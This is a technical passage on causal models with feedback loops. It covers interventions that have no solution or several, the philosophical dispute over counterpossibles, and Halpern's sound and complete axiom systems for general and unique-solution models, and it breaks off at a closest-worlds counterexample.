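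The third value could stop people from relying on vacuous truths, much as a calculator's error message stops a calculation. But we would need rules for longer sentences that contain counterfactuals. If "Y would be 0" is undefined, we would have to decide whether "Y would be 0, or snow is white" is also undefined, or true because its second half is true. We would also have to decide whether to accept that "if the lamp were dark, it would be dark" is undefined, as the calculator rule implies. And ⟨X←x⟩true would have to remain either true or false, since we need it to tell which counterfactuals are undefined.

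Supervaluation gave Stalnaker's "indeterminate" for the two composers, but it doesn't give that value when there are no solutions. It counts a sentence as true if it is true in every solution and false if it is false in every solution, so with no solutions every sentence meets both conditions.

Presupposition failure is also a doubtful account of ordinary speech. Someone can explain why whales aren't fish by saying, "If whales were fish, they would behave quite differently". The remark is sensible even if everyone in the conversation knows that whales could not have been fish.

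### Excluding the model

Galles and Pearl avoid the question by allowing only unique-solution models. The table's first and last columns then never apply, and the three rules agree. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, are stricter. They consider only recursive models and say that most of the literature does the same.

This response discards a whole model because of one bad intervention. The lamp model has 27 possible interventions, counting the empty one, because each of its three variables can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone. Of these interventions, 24 leave exactly one solution. Someone who only wants to know what happens if switch Y is held down has no reason to reject the model.

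The requirement also excludes the loop X = Y, Y = 1−X, even though the model has a solution once either variable is set. Barbero keeps such models for this reason and calls them "empty".

Checking the requirement can also take a lot of work. The arabinose model has nine variables, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 interventions to check in each background condition. A single check is enough to exclude this model, because it is bistable in one condition. The real genes are bistable too, so the requirement would exclude the model for correctly reproducing their behavior.

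### Forbidding the intervention

One can also keep the model and forbid particular interventions. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) develop a way to do this in *Causal Models with Constraints*. They start from models whose variables are related by definition as well as by cause, such as a weight in pounds and the same weight in kilograms. An ordinary causal model allows an intervention on each variable separately, so the weight could be set to 100 kilograms and 100 pounds at once.

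In a *causal model with constraints*, the modeller specifies equations and a set of allowed states. A state is a solution only if it satisfies the equations and belongs to the allowed set. Some endogenous variables may have no equation, so only the constraints limit their values.

Suppose two researchers study heatstroke, one measuring temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. Beckers and colleagues combine their work in a model with these parts:

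- TC = U, where TC is the temperature in Celsius and U is exogenous
- HS = 1 if TC is at least 40, and HS = 0 otherwise, where HS stands for heatstroke
- the constraint TF = 1.8 × TC + 32, where TF is the temperature in Fahrenheit and has no equation of its own

In the context U = 35, the solution is TC = 35, TF = 95 and HS = 0. The intervention TC←40 replaces the first equation. The constraint then makes TF equal 104, and the patient has heatstroke.

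The intervention TF←104 should describe the same change, but it has no solution. The equation TC = U still keeps TC at 35, and the constraint does not allow TC to be 35 when TF is 104. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an operation, disc(TC), which *disconnects* TC by removing its equation without giving it a new value. If we disconnect TC and set TF to 104, the constraint makes TC equal 40, and HS is 1, as it should be.

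Counterfactuals about an intervention forbidden in this way still need a truth rule. Formally, a forbidden intervention is one without a solution, and Beckers and colleagues apply the all-solutions rule to it. If we set TF to 104 without disconnecting TC, it's vacuously true both that the patient would have heatstroke and that the patient would not. They say a more systematic account of which interventions are meaningful would be useful.

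Vacuous truth is also useful in their framework. They prove that a claim holds after disconnecting a variable exactly when it holds after setting that variable to each value in its range. When TF is 104, the constraint rules out every value of TC except 40. Setting TC to any other value leaves no solution, so "the patient would have heatstroke" is vacuously true there, and only the case TC = 40 can make it false. If we instead required a solution to exist for each value, the excluded temperatures would make the whole claim false.

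This approach requires the modeller to know which variables to disconnect from their equations. In another of their examples, a patient's total cholesterol is the sum of three kinds, each with its own equation. If we raise the total and change nothing else, there is no solution. If we also disconnect one kind, it accounts for the whole increase and the solution is unique. If we disconnect all three, any combination with the right sum is a solution. Specifying which variables to disconnect can therefore turn an intervention with no solution into one with many.

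*Generalized structural equation models*, which Peters and Halpern introduced in 2021, go further by dropping the equations. The modeller directly lists the possible outcomes of each intervention in each context, and can give W←0 whatever outcomes seem right. But mechanisms then no longer explain why those outcomes follow.

### The dispute over impossible "if" clauses

Philosophers have a similar dispute about *counterpossibles*, which are counterfactuals with impossible "if" clauses. If A is impossible, there are no possible worlds where A is true, so on Lewis's theory "if A were the case, C would be the case" is vacuously true for every C. Lewis described the attitude behind this as shrugging and saying, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

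*Vacuism* is the view that all counterpossibles are true. The standard objection uses a pair of examples from Daniel Nolan, in which Thomas Hobbes secretly squares the circle with ruler and compass, which is impossible. According to vacuism, it is true both that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had done this and that they would not have cared. But the first claim seems false and the second true, since the children would never have heard about it.

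Timothy Williamson, the most prominent current defender of vacuism, argues in a paper also called *Counterpossibles* that the contrary intuitions come from a fallible rule of thumb. When two outcomes are incompatible, we treat "if A, the first would happen" and "if A, the second would happen" as incompatible too. So once we accept that the children would not have cared, we reject the claim that they would have. The rule works as long as A is possible. We make the same mistake with "every golden mountain is a valley", which sounds false but is true in classical logic because there are no golden mountains.

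This explains why it sounds odd to say both that switch Y would be up and that it would be down. Kocurek objects that it doesn't explain why many philosophers still judge some counterpossibles false even when they know the "if" clause is impossible, but don't make the corresponding mistake about golden mountains.

Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, questions whether we follow Williamson's rule at all. The argument starts from another of Williamson's ideas, that something is necessary if it would be true whatever else were the case. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, so it is necessary that Hesperus is Phosphorus. By that definition, Hesperus would be Phosphorus even if Hesperus were not Phosphorus. But we accept that if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, it would not be Phosphorus. The rule therefore tells us to reject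 the claim that it still would be, and to conclude that the identity isn't necessary. The same argument would lead us to deny that any truth is necessary.

Torza proposes limiting the rule to consistent suppositions. If we suppose that a figure is a round square, we accept both that it is round and that it is square. The narrower rule is compatible with vacuism, but under it our way of assessing counterfactuals need not go wrong when the "if" clause is impossible.

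Whether we should accept both positions for switch Y in the lamp example depends on what we suppose. If we suppose only that the lamp is dark, our supposition is consistent, so on Torza's rule we should not accept both. Adding that the rod and the motor both work as before makes the supposition inconsistent if the switches have settled, and we can then derive both positions.

### Counterfactuals at impossible worlds

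Opponents of vacuism usually keep Lewis's theory and add impossible worlds to it. Berto, French and colleagues (2017) give a simple version in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*. The truth of a complex sentence depends on its parts in the usual way at possible worlds, but at impossible worlds each sentence has its truth value independently, so "A and B" can be true while A is false. Hobbes squares the circle at some impossible worlds, and at the closest of these the children don't care, so it is false that they would have cared if he had squared it.

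Allowing impossible worlds weakens the logic of counterfactuals. In Williamson's logic, whatever follows from the consequences of a supposition is also a consequence of it. Berto and colleagues have to reject this principle. In classical logic any contradiction implies any other, so the principle would make it true that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. They keep the principle for possible suppositions by assuming that every possible world is closer than any impossible one.

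Williamson also objects that mathematicians rely on counterpossibles. To prove that there is no largest prime, one can argue that if p were the largest prime, then p! + 1 would be prime, because no number from 2 to p divides it. But it would also be composite, because it is larger than p. If counterpossibles don't obey ordinary mathematics, it's unclear why these steps are true. Berto and colleagues reply that we hold the mathematical facts fixed in a proof. Vacuists, who hold that every counterpossible is trivially true, have to explain how the steps can be informative. Kocurek considers both sides' accounts reasonable but incomplete.

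We used the same kind of argument to show that W←0 has no solution. If the lamp were dark, the switches would match because of the rod, and they would differ because of the motor. An opponent of vacuism could accept both claims and still deny that the lamp would be lit. None of the three rules allows this, because each treats all claims alike when there are no solutions. To accept some claims and reject others, one would have to consider assignments that violate some of the equations, much as Berto and colleagues consider worlds that violate logic.

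Williamson's remaining objection is that, without vacuism, replacing one name with another for the same thing can change whether a counterfactual is true. He finds this implausible because counterfactuals are about things, not their names. But in the heatstroke model, switching between two variables that measure the same quantity can likewise change the result of an intervention. "The temperature is 40 degrees Celsius" and "the temperature is 104 degrees Fahrenheit" describe the same state, yet TC←40 has a solution and TF←104 has none.

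### Impossible situations and incomplete models

The dispute about counterpossibles matters for causal models only if an unsolvable intervention is impossible in the philosophers' sense. Some unsolvable interventions are, such as one Beckers and colleagues mention, which sets one kind of cholesterol to 120, another to 70 and their total to 180. This is arithmetically impossible, so vacuists and their opponents will disagree about it as they do about the Hobbes example.

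The lamp is different, because a dark lamp is possible. The model has solutions with W = 0, for example when someone holds switch Y down. But the lamp can't stay dark while the rod and the motor both work and the switches come to rest. Kocurek separates counterpossibles from counterfactuals whose "if" clauses merely break a law of nature, such as "if something had travelled faster than light", and says that the latter don't raise the same puzzle about vacuous truth. Lewis could evaluate them by considering worlds with different laws. He would also find possible worlds with a dark lamp, so his shrug gives little support to calling every claim about W←0 true.

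In a real lamp, something would happen when we pulled the plug, but we can't tell from the equations which part is weaker. The motor might stall, which we can represent by disconnecting Z. This leaves the solutions (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with the switches in the same position. Or the rod might snap, in which case we disconnect Y and get (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), with the switches in opposite positions.

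It's also possible that nothing would break and the switches would keep moving. If both start up and update simultaneously, Z goes down, then Y goes down, then Z comes up, then Y comes up, and this four-step cycle repeats. It is then true that the lamp would be dark, but not true that Y would settle up or that Y would settle down. None of the three rules gives this combination of answers, because the all-solutions rule makes all three claims true and the other two rules make them all false.

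So W←0 has no solution because the model is incomplete. The same is true of TF←104, where the model omits the fact that the Celsius temperature should change too. For the lamp, the missing information is how strong the parts are or when they move. Until someone adds it, we can know that the switches would not come to rest with every part working, but not where switch Y would be.

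## Checking which inferences stay valid: Halpern's axioms for unique-solution and general models

In the lamp model, even if the lamp is lit and switch Y is up, it doesn't follow that Y would still be up if someone wired the lamp to stay lit. The inference seems safe, but the intervention W←1 adds a solution in which both switches are down. Knowing which patterns of inference are safe helps people derive new counterfactuals from ones they already accept without going back to the equations.

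An *axiom system* consists of formulas we may assume (the axioms) and rules for deriving further formulas from them. A formula is *valid* for a class of models if it is true in every context of every model in the class. The system is *sound* if every formula we can prove in it is valid, and *complete* if we can prove every valid formula in it. Halpern gives a sound and complete system for each of his three classes of models. Comparing them shows exactly which inferences depend on having a unique solution.

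### The axioms for unique-solution models

In the formulas below, A and B are two different endogenous variables, with values a and b. The letter I stands for any intervention on other variables, possibly empty, and [I, A←a] means carrying out I and A←a together. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then".

| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| C0 | Every formula that is true by propositional logic alone, such as "φ or not-φ" |
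| C1, equality | [I](A=a) ⇒ not [I](A=a′), if a and a′ are different values |
| C2, definiteness | [I](A=a₁) or [I](A=a₂) or …, with one entry for each value of A |
| C3, composition | ([I](A=a) and [I](B=b)) ⇒ [I, A←a](B=b) |
| C4, effectiveness | [I, A←a](A=a) |
| C5, reversibility | ([I, B←b](A=a) and [I, A←a](B=b)) ⇒ [I](A=a) |

The only rule is *modus ponens*, which lets us infer ψ from φ and φ ⇒ ψ.

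The equality and definiteness axioms together give each variable exactly one value after an intervention. Effectiveness guarantees that a variable takes the value an intervention sets it to. Composition guarantees that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes no other variable. In the forest fire model, for example, if lightning struck and the forest burned, the forest would also have burned if someone had made lightning strike.

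Halpern's loop X = Y, Y = −X over {−1, 0, 1} illustrates reversibility. Setting X to 0 makes Y equal 0, and setting Y to 0 makes X equal 0, so reversibility lets us conclude, correctly, that both variables are 0 when nobody intervenes. It doesn't apply to X = 1, because setting X to 1 makes Y equal −1, but setting Y to −1 makes X equal −1, not 1.

To see why the axiom is sound, suppose that the model has the solution s under B←b, with A = a, and the solution t under A←a, with B = b. Both s and t also solve the equations that remain when we set A and B together. Those equations have only one solution, so s and t are the same. This shared solution satisfies the original equation for A, because B←b doesn't replace it, and the original equation for B, because A←a doesn't replace that one. It therefore solves the model without either intervention, and since the model has only one solution, A =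 a.

Galles and Pearl did not require A and B to be different variables, and neither did Halpern in 2000. Halpern added this condition in the later paper on counterfactual structures. Without it, A and B could both be ML, the arsonist's match. Setting ML to 0 makes ML equal 0, by effectiveness. This would satisfy both premises of reversibility, so we could conclude that nobody lit the match, even in a context where the arsonist did. The general version of reversibility below needs the same condition.

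For recursive models, Halpern adds axiom C6, *recursiveness*, which excludes loops. Let "A affects B" mean that an intervention on A changes B in some context and with some setting of the other variables. Under C6, if X₀ affects X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and so on up to Xₖ, then Xₖ does not affect X₀.

Forbidding pairs of variables that affect each other does not rule out longer loops. Halpern's counterexample has three variables with values 0, 1 and 2. X₀ equals 2 if X₁ = 1 and 0 otherwise. X₁ depends on X₂ in the same way, and X₂ depends on X₀ in the same way. The equations return only 0 or 2, and only an input of 1 changes their output, so intervening on one variable affects just one other. No two variables affect each other, and every intervention leaves one solution, but the three variables still form a loop.

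Reversibility is redundant in recursive models, because A and B cannot both affect each other. If B does not affect A, then A equals a with or without the intervention B←b. If A does not affect B, then B equals b even without the intervention A←a. By composition, setting B to b then does not change A, so A also equals a without B←b.

These axioms also apply to models with loops if the solutions have been shown to be unique. The shrinking condition that Saha and colleagues use is one way to show this. They prove that, under this condition, the model still has a unique solution after interventions that shift and rescale a mechanism instead of replacing it with a constant.

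### What fails in general models

Some later work treats these properties as universal. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) takes composition, effectiveness and reversibility as requirements for systems that produce counterfactual versions of images, and describes them as true of all causal models. Composition, for example, requires that an edit which sets a feature to its existing value leave the image unchanged. The description is correct under Galles and Pearl's definition, which admits only unique-solution models. In general models, only effectiveness survives in its original form. The lamp model provides a counterexample to each of the others:

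| Axiom | Failure with no solution | Failure with several solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | [W←0](Y=0) and [W←0](Y=1) are both true | None |
| Definiteness | None | [W←1](Y=0) and [W←1](Y=1) are both false |
| Composition | [W←0](Y=0) and [W←0](Z=0) are true, but [W←0, Y←0](Z=0) is false | W=1 and Y=1 hold without an intervention, but [W←1](Y=1) is false |
| Effectiveness | None | None |
| Reversibility | [W←0](Y=0) and [Y←0](W=0) are true, but Y=0 is false without an intervention | [W←1, Z←0](Y=0) and [W←1, Y←0](Z=0) are true, but [W←1](Y=0) is false |

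Equality can fail only when there is no solution, so it in effect guarantees that a solution exists. Definiteness in effect guarantees that there is at most one. Halpern called the equality axiom "uniqueness" in an early draft, and Galles and Pearl adopted the name, but Halpern later dropped it because the axiom has nothing to do with uniqueness.

Reversibility fails with several solutions because W←1 leaves a loop between the two switches. The same failure occurs in the two-variable model X = Y, Y = X. Setting X to 0 makes Y equal 0, and setting Y to 0 makes X equal 0, but Y = 0 does not hold in every solution because (1, 1) is also a solution. The soundness argument still shows that (0, 0) is a solution. Only its last step fails, because it assumes that there is no other solution.

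When an intervention leaves no solution, inferences can fail because any claim about what would happen under it is vacuously true. Without an intervention, switch Y is up. Forcing the lamp to be dark leaves no solution, so it is vacuously true that Y would be down if the lamp were dark. It is also true, in the ordinary sense, that the lamp would be dark if Y were down. Together, these claims would imply by reversibility that Y is already down, which is false.

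### The mistake about composition

The failure of composition is easy to overlook. Halpern (2000) remarked in passing that the all-solutions form of composition is valid in general models, repeating a claim from the paper's 1998 conference version. In a 2013 note, the philosopher Jiji Zhang pointed out that this was a mistake, if he had understood the remark correctly.

The mistake seems to come from Halpern's informal explanation of the axiom. He says that if A = a in every solution, then setting A to a leaves the same solutions as before. Every old solution does remain a solution, because it satisfies the new equation A = a and the other equations haven't changed. But new solutions can also appear, as (1, 0, 0) does after W←1.

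So in a general model, we can't predict the effect of setting a variable to a value from what happens when the variable takes that value without intervention. The next section returns to *solution-conservative* models, in which setting a variable to a value it already takes in some solution adds no solutions.

The mistake does not affect Halpern's axiom system for general models, which uses a different form of composition. If some solution has A = a and B = b, then some solution after A←a also has B = b. This is valid because every solution with A = a remains a solution after A←a. In the lamp model, (1, 1, 1) is still a solution after W←1, so Y might still be up.

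### The repaired axioms

Halpern states the general system in a richer language. The language of axioms C1–C5 allows "and", "or" and "not" between counterfactuals, but only a single statement such as A = a can follow the brackets. In unique-solution models we can always move "or" and "not" outside the brackets, but this isn't true of general models, so their language has to allow combinations such as "Y = 0 or Z = 1" after the brackets.

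Suppose that after W←1, the switches Y and Z are either both up or both down. In a second model, W←1 leaves one switch up and the other down, but either could be the one that is up. In both models, Y might be 0 or 1 and so might Z, so every claim about the value of a single variable after W←1 has the same truth value in both. The formula [W←1](Y = Z), where Y = Z is short for "Y and Z are both 0, or both 1", distinguishes the two models because it compares the values of Y and Z within each solution. To express this in the simpler language, we would have to describe what happens when we also fix one of the switches, which amounts to writing out the equations.

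Halpern says he could not find a complete axiom system for general models in the simpler language. He also doubts that one would be very interesting, because we want a language in which we can say both that every solution has a property and that some solution does.

In the table, R stands for all the variables other than A, B and those in I, and r for a list of their values. S stands for any list of variables, and s for their values.

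| Original | General version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | D0: the same | Nothing, except that the language is richer |
| C1 | D1: [I](A=a ⇒ A≠a′) | The comparison takes place within each solution |
| C2 | D2: [I](A=a₁ or A=a₂ or …) | "Or" has moved inside the brackets |
| C3 | D3: ⟨I⟩(A=a and S=s) ⇒ ⟨I, A←a⟩(S=s) | "In all" has become "in some", and S can contain several variables |
| C4 | D4: the same | Nothing |
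| C5 | D5: (⟨I, B←b⟩(A=a and R=r) and ⟨I, A←a⟩(B=b and R=r)) ⇒ ⟨I⟩(A=a and B=b and R=r) | "In all" has become "in some", and the premises must agree on every remaining variable |

D1 and D2 are vacuously true after W←0, and they are true after W←1 because Y has exactly one value in each of the two solutions.

Reversibility needs the extra clause R = r because its two premises could otherwise describe different solutions. Suppose that Y and Z copy each other, that A = Y, and that B = 1−Y. Setting A to 1 allows a solution where B is 1 and Y and Z are 0. Setting B to 1 allows a solution where A is 1 and Y and Z are 1. Without an intervention, A and B always differ, so no solution has both equal to 1. D5 does not apply because Y and Z have different values in the two solutions. Barbero finds that a some-solution form of reversibility can fail when the laws are indeterministic and the model represents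 more than one possible state of affairs.

The general system also needs four axioms that had no counterpart in the original list:

- **D7, distribution:** if φ holds in every solution after I, and so does φ ⇒ ψ, then ψ holds in every solution after I.
- **D8, generalization:** a formula that is true by propositional logic alone holds in every solution after any intervention.
- **D9, unique solutions when one variable is free:** if I fixes every variable except A, then ⟨I⟩true holds, and so does [I](A=a) for some value a.
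- **D11, separability:** there is a solution after I in which φ holds in context u and ψ holds in a different context u′ exactly when there is a solution for each context separately.

D7 and D8 are standard in logics with operators like [I]. D9 holds because a structural equation is a function. D11 means that the solutions in one context do not restrict the solutions in another. We need it only if a formula can mention several contexts. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2021) leaves the context out of the formula, and the same proof then shows that the axioms without D11 are sound and complete.

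The system for general models consists of D0–D5, D7–D9, D11 and modus ponens. Adding D10, which extends D9 to every intervention, however many variables it leaves free, gives the system for unique-solution models. Then adding D6, which is the same as C6, restricts the system to recursive models.

Beckers objects to D9 because it makes the same assumption as the "at most one outcome" part of D10, for the special case in which we fix all variables but one. Someone who thinks that an equation can return several values will reject both.

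### How the completeness proof works

Halpern proves completeness by showing how to build a model from a description. A formula is *consistent* if we can't prove its negation from the axioms. Completeness follows if every consistent formula is true in some model. If a valid formula had no proof, its negation would be consistent and therefore true in some model, so the formula would not be valid.

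The proof first extends the consistent formula to a full description, a consistent set of formulas that contains either φ or not-φ for every φ in the language. Each variable's equation then comes from the formulas in which an intervention fixes all the other variables. A full description of the lamp model contains [Y←1, Z←1](W=1) and, for the other three settings of the switches, [Y←y, Z←z](W=0). These four formulas give the equation W = Y AND Z. D9 and D1 guarantee that the description gives the remaining variable exactly one value under each such intervention.

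We still have to show that the model we built agrees with the description about interventions that leave more variables free. We only need to consider formulas stating that a particular assignment s is a solution after an intervention, because the other axioms let us break more complicated formulas down to this form. For instance, D2 lets us replace "A is not 0" with a list of the other values A could have.

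The argument is by induction on the number of free variables. Suppose the model agrees with the description whenever an intervention leaves k variables free. Now let the intervention I leave k+1 variables free, including A and B, and let a and b be the values of A and B in the assignment s.

Suppose first that, according to the description, s is a solution after I. By composition, the description also contains the statements that s is a solution after I with A←a added, and after I with B←b added. Each of these interventions leaves only k variables free, so s actually satisfies the equations that remain in each case. The first case covers the equation of every variable left free by I except A, and the second covers A's equation. So s satisfies all the equations that remain after I.

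For the other direction, suppose that s satisfies all those equations. Then s also satisfies the equations that remain if we also set A to a, or B to b. The model and the description match in these two cases, so the description contains the statement that s is a solution in each. Reversibility combines these two statements into the statement that s is a solution after I.

For example, the description contains the facts that, after W←1, Z would be 0 if we also set Y to 0, and Y would be 0 if we also set Z to 0. By reversibility, there is a solution after W←1 in which Y and Z are both 0.

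The proof for unique-solution models follows the same plan, but here reversibility rules out a second solution. Composition shows that the values in the description form a solution. Suppose a second solution gave A a different value a′ and some other free variable B the value b′. By the induction hypothesis, the description would contain [I, B←b′](A=a′) and [I, A←a′](B=b′). Reversibility would then give [I](A=a′), which contradicts equality. This argument makes precise the statement in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* that reversibility prevents multiple solutions due to feedback.

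Galles and Pearl had already proved a completeness result for models whose variables have a fixed, known causal order. Their language had no "or" or "not", so it could not express equality or definiteness, which are among their axioms. A proof could therefore start and finish with formulas in the language but would have to use formulas outside it in between. Halpern's proofs use only formulas from a single language.

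### How hard it is to check a set of claims

Someone who has collected several causal claims may want to know whether some model in the class satisfies all of them. We can also use a satisfiability test to check validity, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable.

Halpern shows that if we fix a finite set of variables and their ranges in advance, the time needed to check a formula grows only linearly with its length. This follows trivially because there are finitely many models and we can try each one. But the number of models can be enormous. With three on/off variables and no exogenous ones, each variable has 16 possible equations, which gives 16³ = 4,096 models. With ten on/off variables, there are 2⁵¹²⁰ models.

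The result is more informative if we treat the variables and their ranges as part of the input. Checking satisfiability for recursive models is then *NP-complete*, meaning that it is NP-hard and that we can quickly verify a correct guess. It is NP-hard because it includes the problem of deciding whether an ordinary propositional formula can be true, with each proposition represented by an on/off variable.

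For the other half of the result, Halpern guesses an order for the variables and the solution for each intervention that the formula mentions, rather than a whole model, because writing out a model's equations could take far too long. We can quickly check that these solutions make the formula true and are compatible with the order. Two solutions in the same context conflict with the order if they give some variable different values even though they agree on all earlier variables and neither intervention sets that variable. If there is no such conflict, equations with these solutions exist.

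For unique-solution and general models, Halpern proves that the problem is NP-hard. He believes it is NP-complete but could not prove it. The method for recursive models doesn't carry over directly because it depends on an ordering of the variables. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) later showed that checking formulas about the probabilities of counterfactuals takes at most polynomial space, meaning that the memory required grows no faster than some power of the formula's length. But this result is for recursive models, so it doesn't settle Halpern's question.

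### Variables that nobody mentions

Suppose a formula mentions three of a model's 100 variables. In recursive and unique-solution models, we can ignore the other 97 when we check whether the formula is satisfiable, because if the large model makes the formula true, we can build a model with only those three variables that also makes it true. In the small model, the equation for each variable gives the value it has in the large model when we set the other two.

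This fails for general models. Consider the claim that if X were 0, then Y might be 0 and Y might be 1:

⟨X←0⟩(Y=0) and ⟨X←0⟩(Y=1).

The formula cannot be true if X and Y are the only variables, because X←0 then leaves only one solution. But it is true in Halpern's three-variable model X = Y ⊕ Z, Y = X ⊕ Z, Z = X ⊕ Y, even though it doesn't mention Z. In that model, X←0 reduces the other two equations to Y = Z and Z = Y, which have two solutions, Y = Z = 0 and Y = Z = 1.

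In general models, then, we can't tell whether a set of claims is consistent by considering only the variables they mention, but we never need many more. Halpern shows that if the original set of variables is large enough, we can replace all the unmentioned ones with a single new variable. Each value of this variable is a complete list of values for the mentioned variables. The new variable copies the current values of the mentioned variables, and their equations use it to check whether those values formed a solution in the original model. This creates a loop through the new variable, which can allow several solutions, much as Z does in the example.

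The full set of variables is "large enough" if it has more than n² + n possible assignments, where n is the number of possible assignments to the mentioned variables. With two mentioned on/off variables, n is 4, so the full set needs more than 20 assignments, which five on/off variables provide. If the full set has n² + n assignments or fewer, we keep all of its variables, but there can't be many of them.

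### Models without equations

Some of the axioms hold because models consist of equations, and others would hold however we determined the results of an intervention. We can separate the two by returning to generalized structural-equations models, which list the outcomes of each intervention directly. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, also let the modeller specify which interventions are allowed. The only requirement is that, in every outcome, the intervened variables have the values set by the intervention.

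Peters and Halpern developed these models for systems that change continuously over time. Such systems need infinitely many variables, so they can have several solutions even without a loop. Suppose X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃, and so on forever, where each variable is 0 or 1. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, but "all 0" and "all 1" are both solutions. The usual method of solving the equations in order doesn't work, because there is no first variable to start from. Continuous time causes the same difficulty, because there is always another moment between any two.

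Every ordinary model is equivalent to a generalized one, because we can list the solutions of its equations as the outcomes. But generalized models don't come with a causal graph, so methods that rely on the graph don't apply to them.

Halpern and Peters show that D0, D1, D2, D4, D7 and D8, with modus ponens, form a sound and complete system for generalized models with finitely many variables and values. These axioms require only that each variable have exactly one value in each outcome, that interventions succeed, and that ordinary logic apply within each outcome. They also show that each of several further axioms corresponds to a separate property:

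| Axiom | Property |
|---|---|
| D3, composition | *Coherence*: if A = a in some outcome of I, then that outcome is also an outcome of I together with A←a |
| First half of D10 | Every intervention has at least one outcome |
| Second half of D10 | Every intervention has at most one outcome |
| D6⁺, a stronger form of recursiveness | The model has no loops |

We can add any of these axioms without the others, and the resulting system is sound and complete for the models with the corresponding properties. Coherence always holds in ordinary models, because a solution remains a solution when we set a variable to the value it already has.

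Coherence can fail for sensible reasons in a generalized model. Suppose the modeller decides that the lamp's rod would snap if someone unplugged the lamp, so that W←0 has the outcomes (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). All other interventions keep the outcomes given by the equations. In the first outcome, Z is up and Y is down. But if someone unplugs the lamp and holds Z up, the motor no longer pulls against the rod, so the rod doesn't snap and Y is up. Fixing Z at the value it already has in that outcome changes the result, because it removes the strain that broke the rod. D3 is therefore an assumption about how mechanisms work, and it can be wrong for a system whose parts break when they work against each other.

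The stronger form of recursiveness is necessary because a variable can affect two others jointly without affecting either one separately. Halpern and Peters give an example with three on/off variables, A, B and C. Setting C to 0 allows two outcomes, both with A and B equal, and setting C to 1 allows two outcomes, both with A and B different. In either case, A and B can each be 0 or 1, so D6 does not detect an effect of C on either one alone, even though C affects how they are related. A and B likewise each affect how the other two variables are related, so in any ordering, a later variable affects earlier ones. D6⁺ detects this because it covers the values of several variables together. In ordinary models, the two versions are equivalent.

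If a variable can take infinitely many values, such as any real number, the definiteness axiom D2 would need an infinitely long "or". Halpern and Peters replace it with a rule of inference that uses the fact that a formula mentions only finitely many values. Suppose we can show that a claim ψ would require X to differ from each value the formula mentions and from one value it doesn't mention. The unmentioned values are interchangeable with respect to the formula, so we have ruled out every value of X and can conclude that ψ is false.

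Even with this rule, formulas in the language can't always distinguish models with different outcomes. For example, two models might each have infinitely many binary variables and allow only the empty intervention. The first model's outcomes are all assignments with finitely many 0s, and the second's are all assignments with finitely many 1s. The models share no outcomes, but every formula has the same truth value in both, because a formula mentions only finitely many variables, and these can take any combination of values in either model.

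Halpern and Peters say that D5 and D9 don't seem meaningful for generalized models and don't represent particularly interesting properties, since D5 always mentions every variable and D9 applies only when an intervention fixes all but one variable. But when there are finitely many variables, the completeness proof uses D9 to read off the equations and D5 to reconstruct the solutions from them. If all interventions are allowed, a finite generalized model that satisfies the full general system has the same outcomes as some ordinary model, so the axioms capture everything that follows from having equations.

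This is no longer true if we forbid some interventions. Halpern and Peters describe a game in which Suzy chooses one of two shells, and the first hides a dollar. Whichever shell she turns over, the house turns over the other. Let S₁ and S₂ equal 1 if the corresponding shell is turned over, and let Z equal 1 if she wins the dollar. The only allowed interventions are Suzy's two choices:

- S₁←1 has the outcome S₁ = 1, S₂ = 1, Z = 1.
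- S₂←1 has the outcome S₁ = 1, S₂ = 1, Z = 0.

No ordinary model with these three variables and one context can have both outcomes. Its equation for Z would have to return 1 and 0 for the same inputs, because both shells end up turned over in either case. But the game satisfies every axiom of the general system. The conflict would appear under an intervention that sets both shells at once, but that intervention isn't allowed, so D9 can't apply to it. A modeller who forbids unsolvable interventions may therefore be left with claims that no set of equations can satisfy, even though the claims are consistent with the axioms.

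## Testing whether the answers can be read as truths about closest possible worlds

In the lamp model, the lamp is lit and switch Y is up. On Lewis and Stalnaker's theory, it is therefore true that Y would be up if the lamp were lit, because the actual world is closest to itself. Under the all-solutions rule, which evaluates this counterfactual using the intervention W←1, it is false.

For some looped models, no ordering of worlds by closeness gives the right answers, so a model's solutions cannot always serve as closest worlds. If they could, results about Lewis's logic would carry over to causal models. Causal models would also gain a meaning for "if" clauses that contain "or", which Halpern and Pass count among the advantages of Lewis's framework.

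### Closeness and centering

Here a world is an assignment of values to all the variables. Each world w has its own ordering, which ranks worlds by how close they are to w and determines which worlds are relevant to Lewis's rule. The ordering must be transitive, so if one world is closer to w than a second, and the second is closer than a third, the first is closer than the third.

*Centering* requires each world to be closer to itself than any other world is. It has two consequences. If A and C are both true, then C would be true if A were. If A is true and C is false, then it's false that C would be true if A were. *Weak centering* allows other worlds to be as close to a world as it is to itself, but no closer. It preserves the second consequence but not the first.

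We apply this to a causal model by treating the solutions after X←x as the closest worlds where X = x. Halpern proves that this reading works for every recursive model. Suppose that the forest burns only if there is both lightning and a lit match, and that both are present. The closest world without the match then has lightning and no fire. Closeness therefore can't be a simple count of the variables that differ, because a world with lightning and a fire but no match would differ from the actual world in fewer variables, yet it violates the equation for fire.

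Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, ranks worlds by the equations they violate, ignoring any violations that the two worlds being compared share. One world is closer if, for each of its remaining violations, the other world has a violation further upstream, and the reverse is not true. Huber adds a condition that favours worlds sharing the actual facts, since otherwise the closest world without the arsonist's match might also lack the lightning.

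Huber applies this rule only to models without loops. If X and Y depend on each other, each is upstream of the other. A world that violates only the equation for X and a world that violates only the equation for Y then have matching violations, so the rule ranks neither world as closer.

### A ring that no ordering fits

Halpern's counterexample has three variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, arranged in a ring. Each is 1 exactly when the variable before it is 1 and the variable after it is 0:

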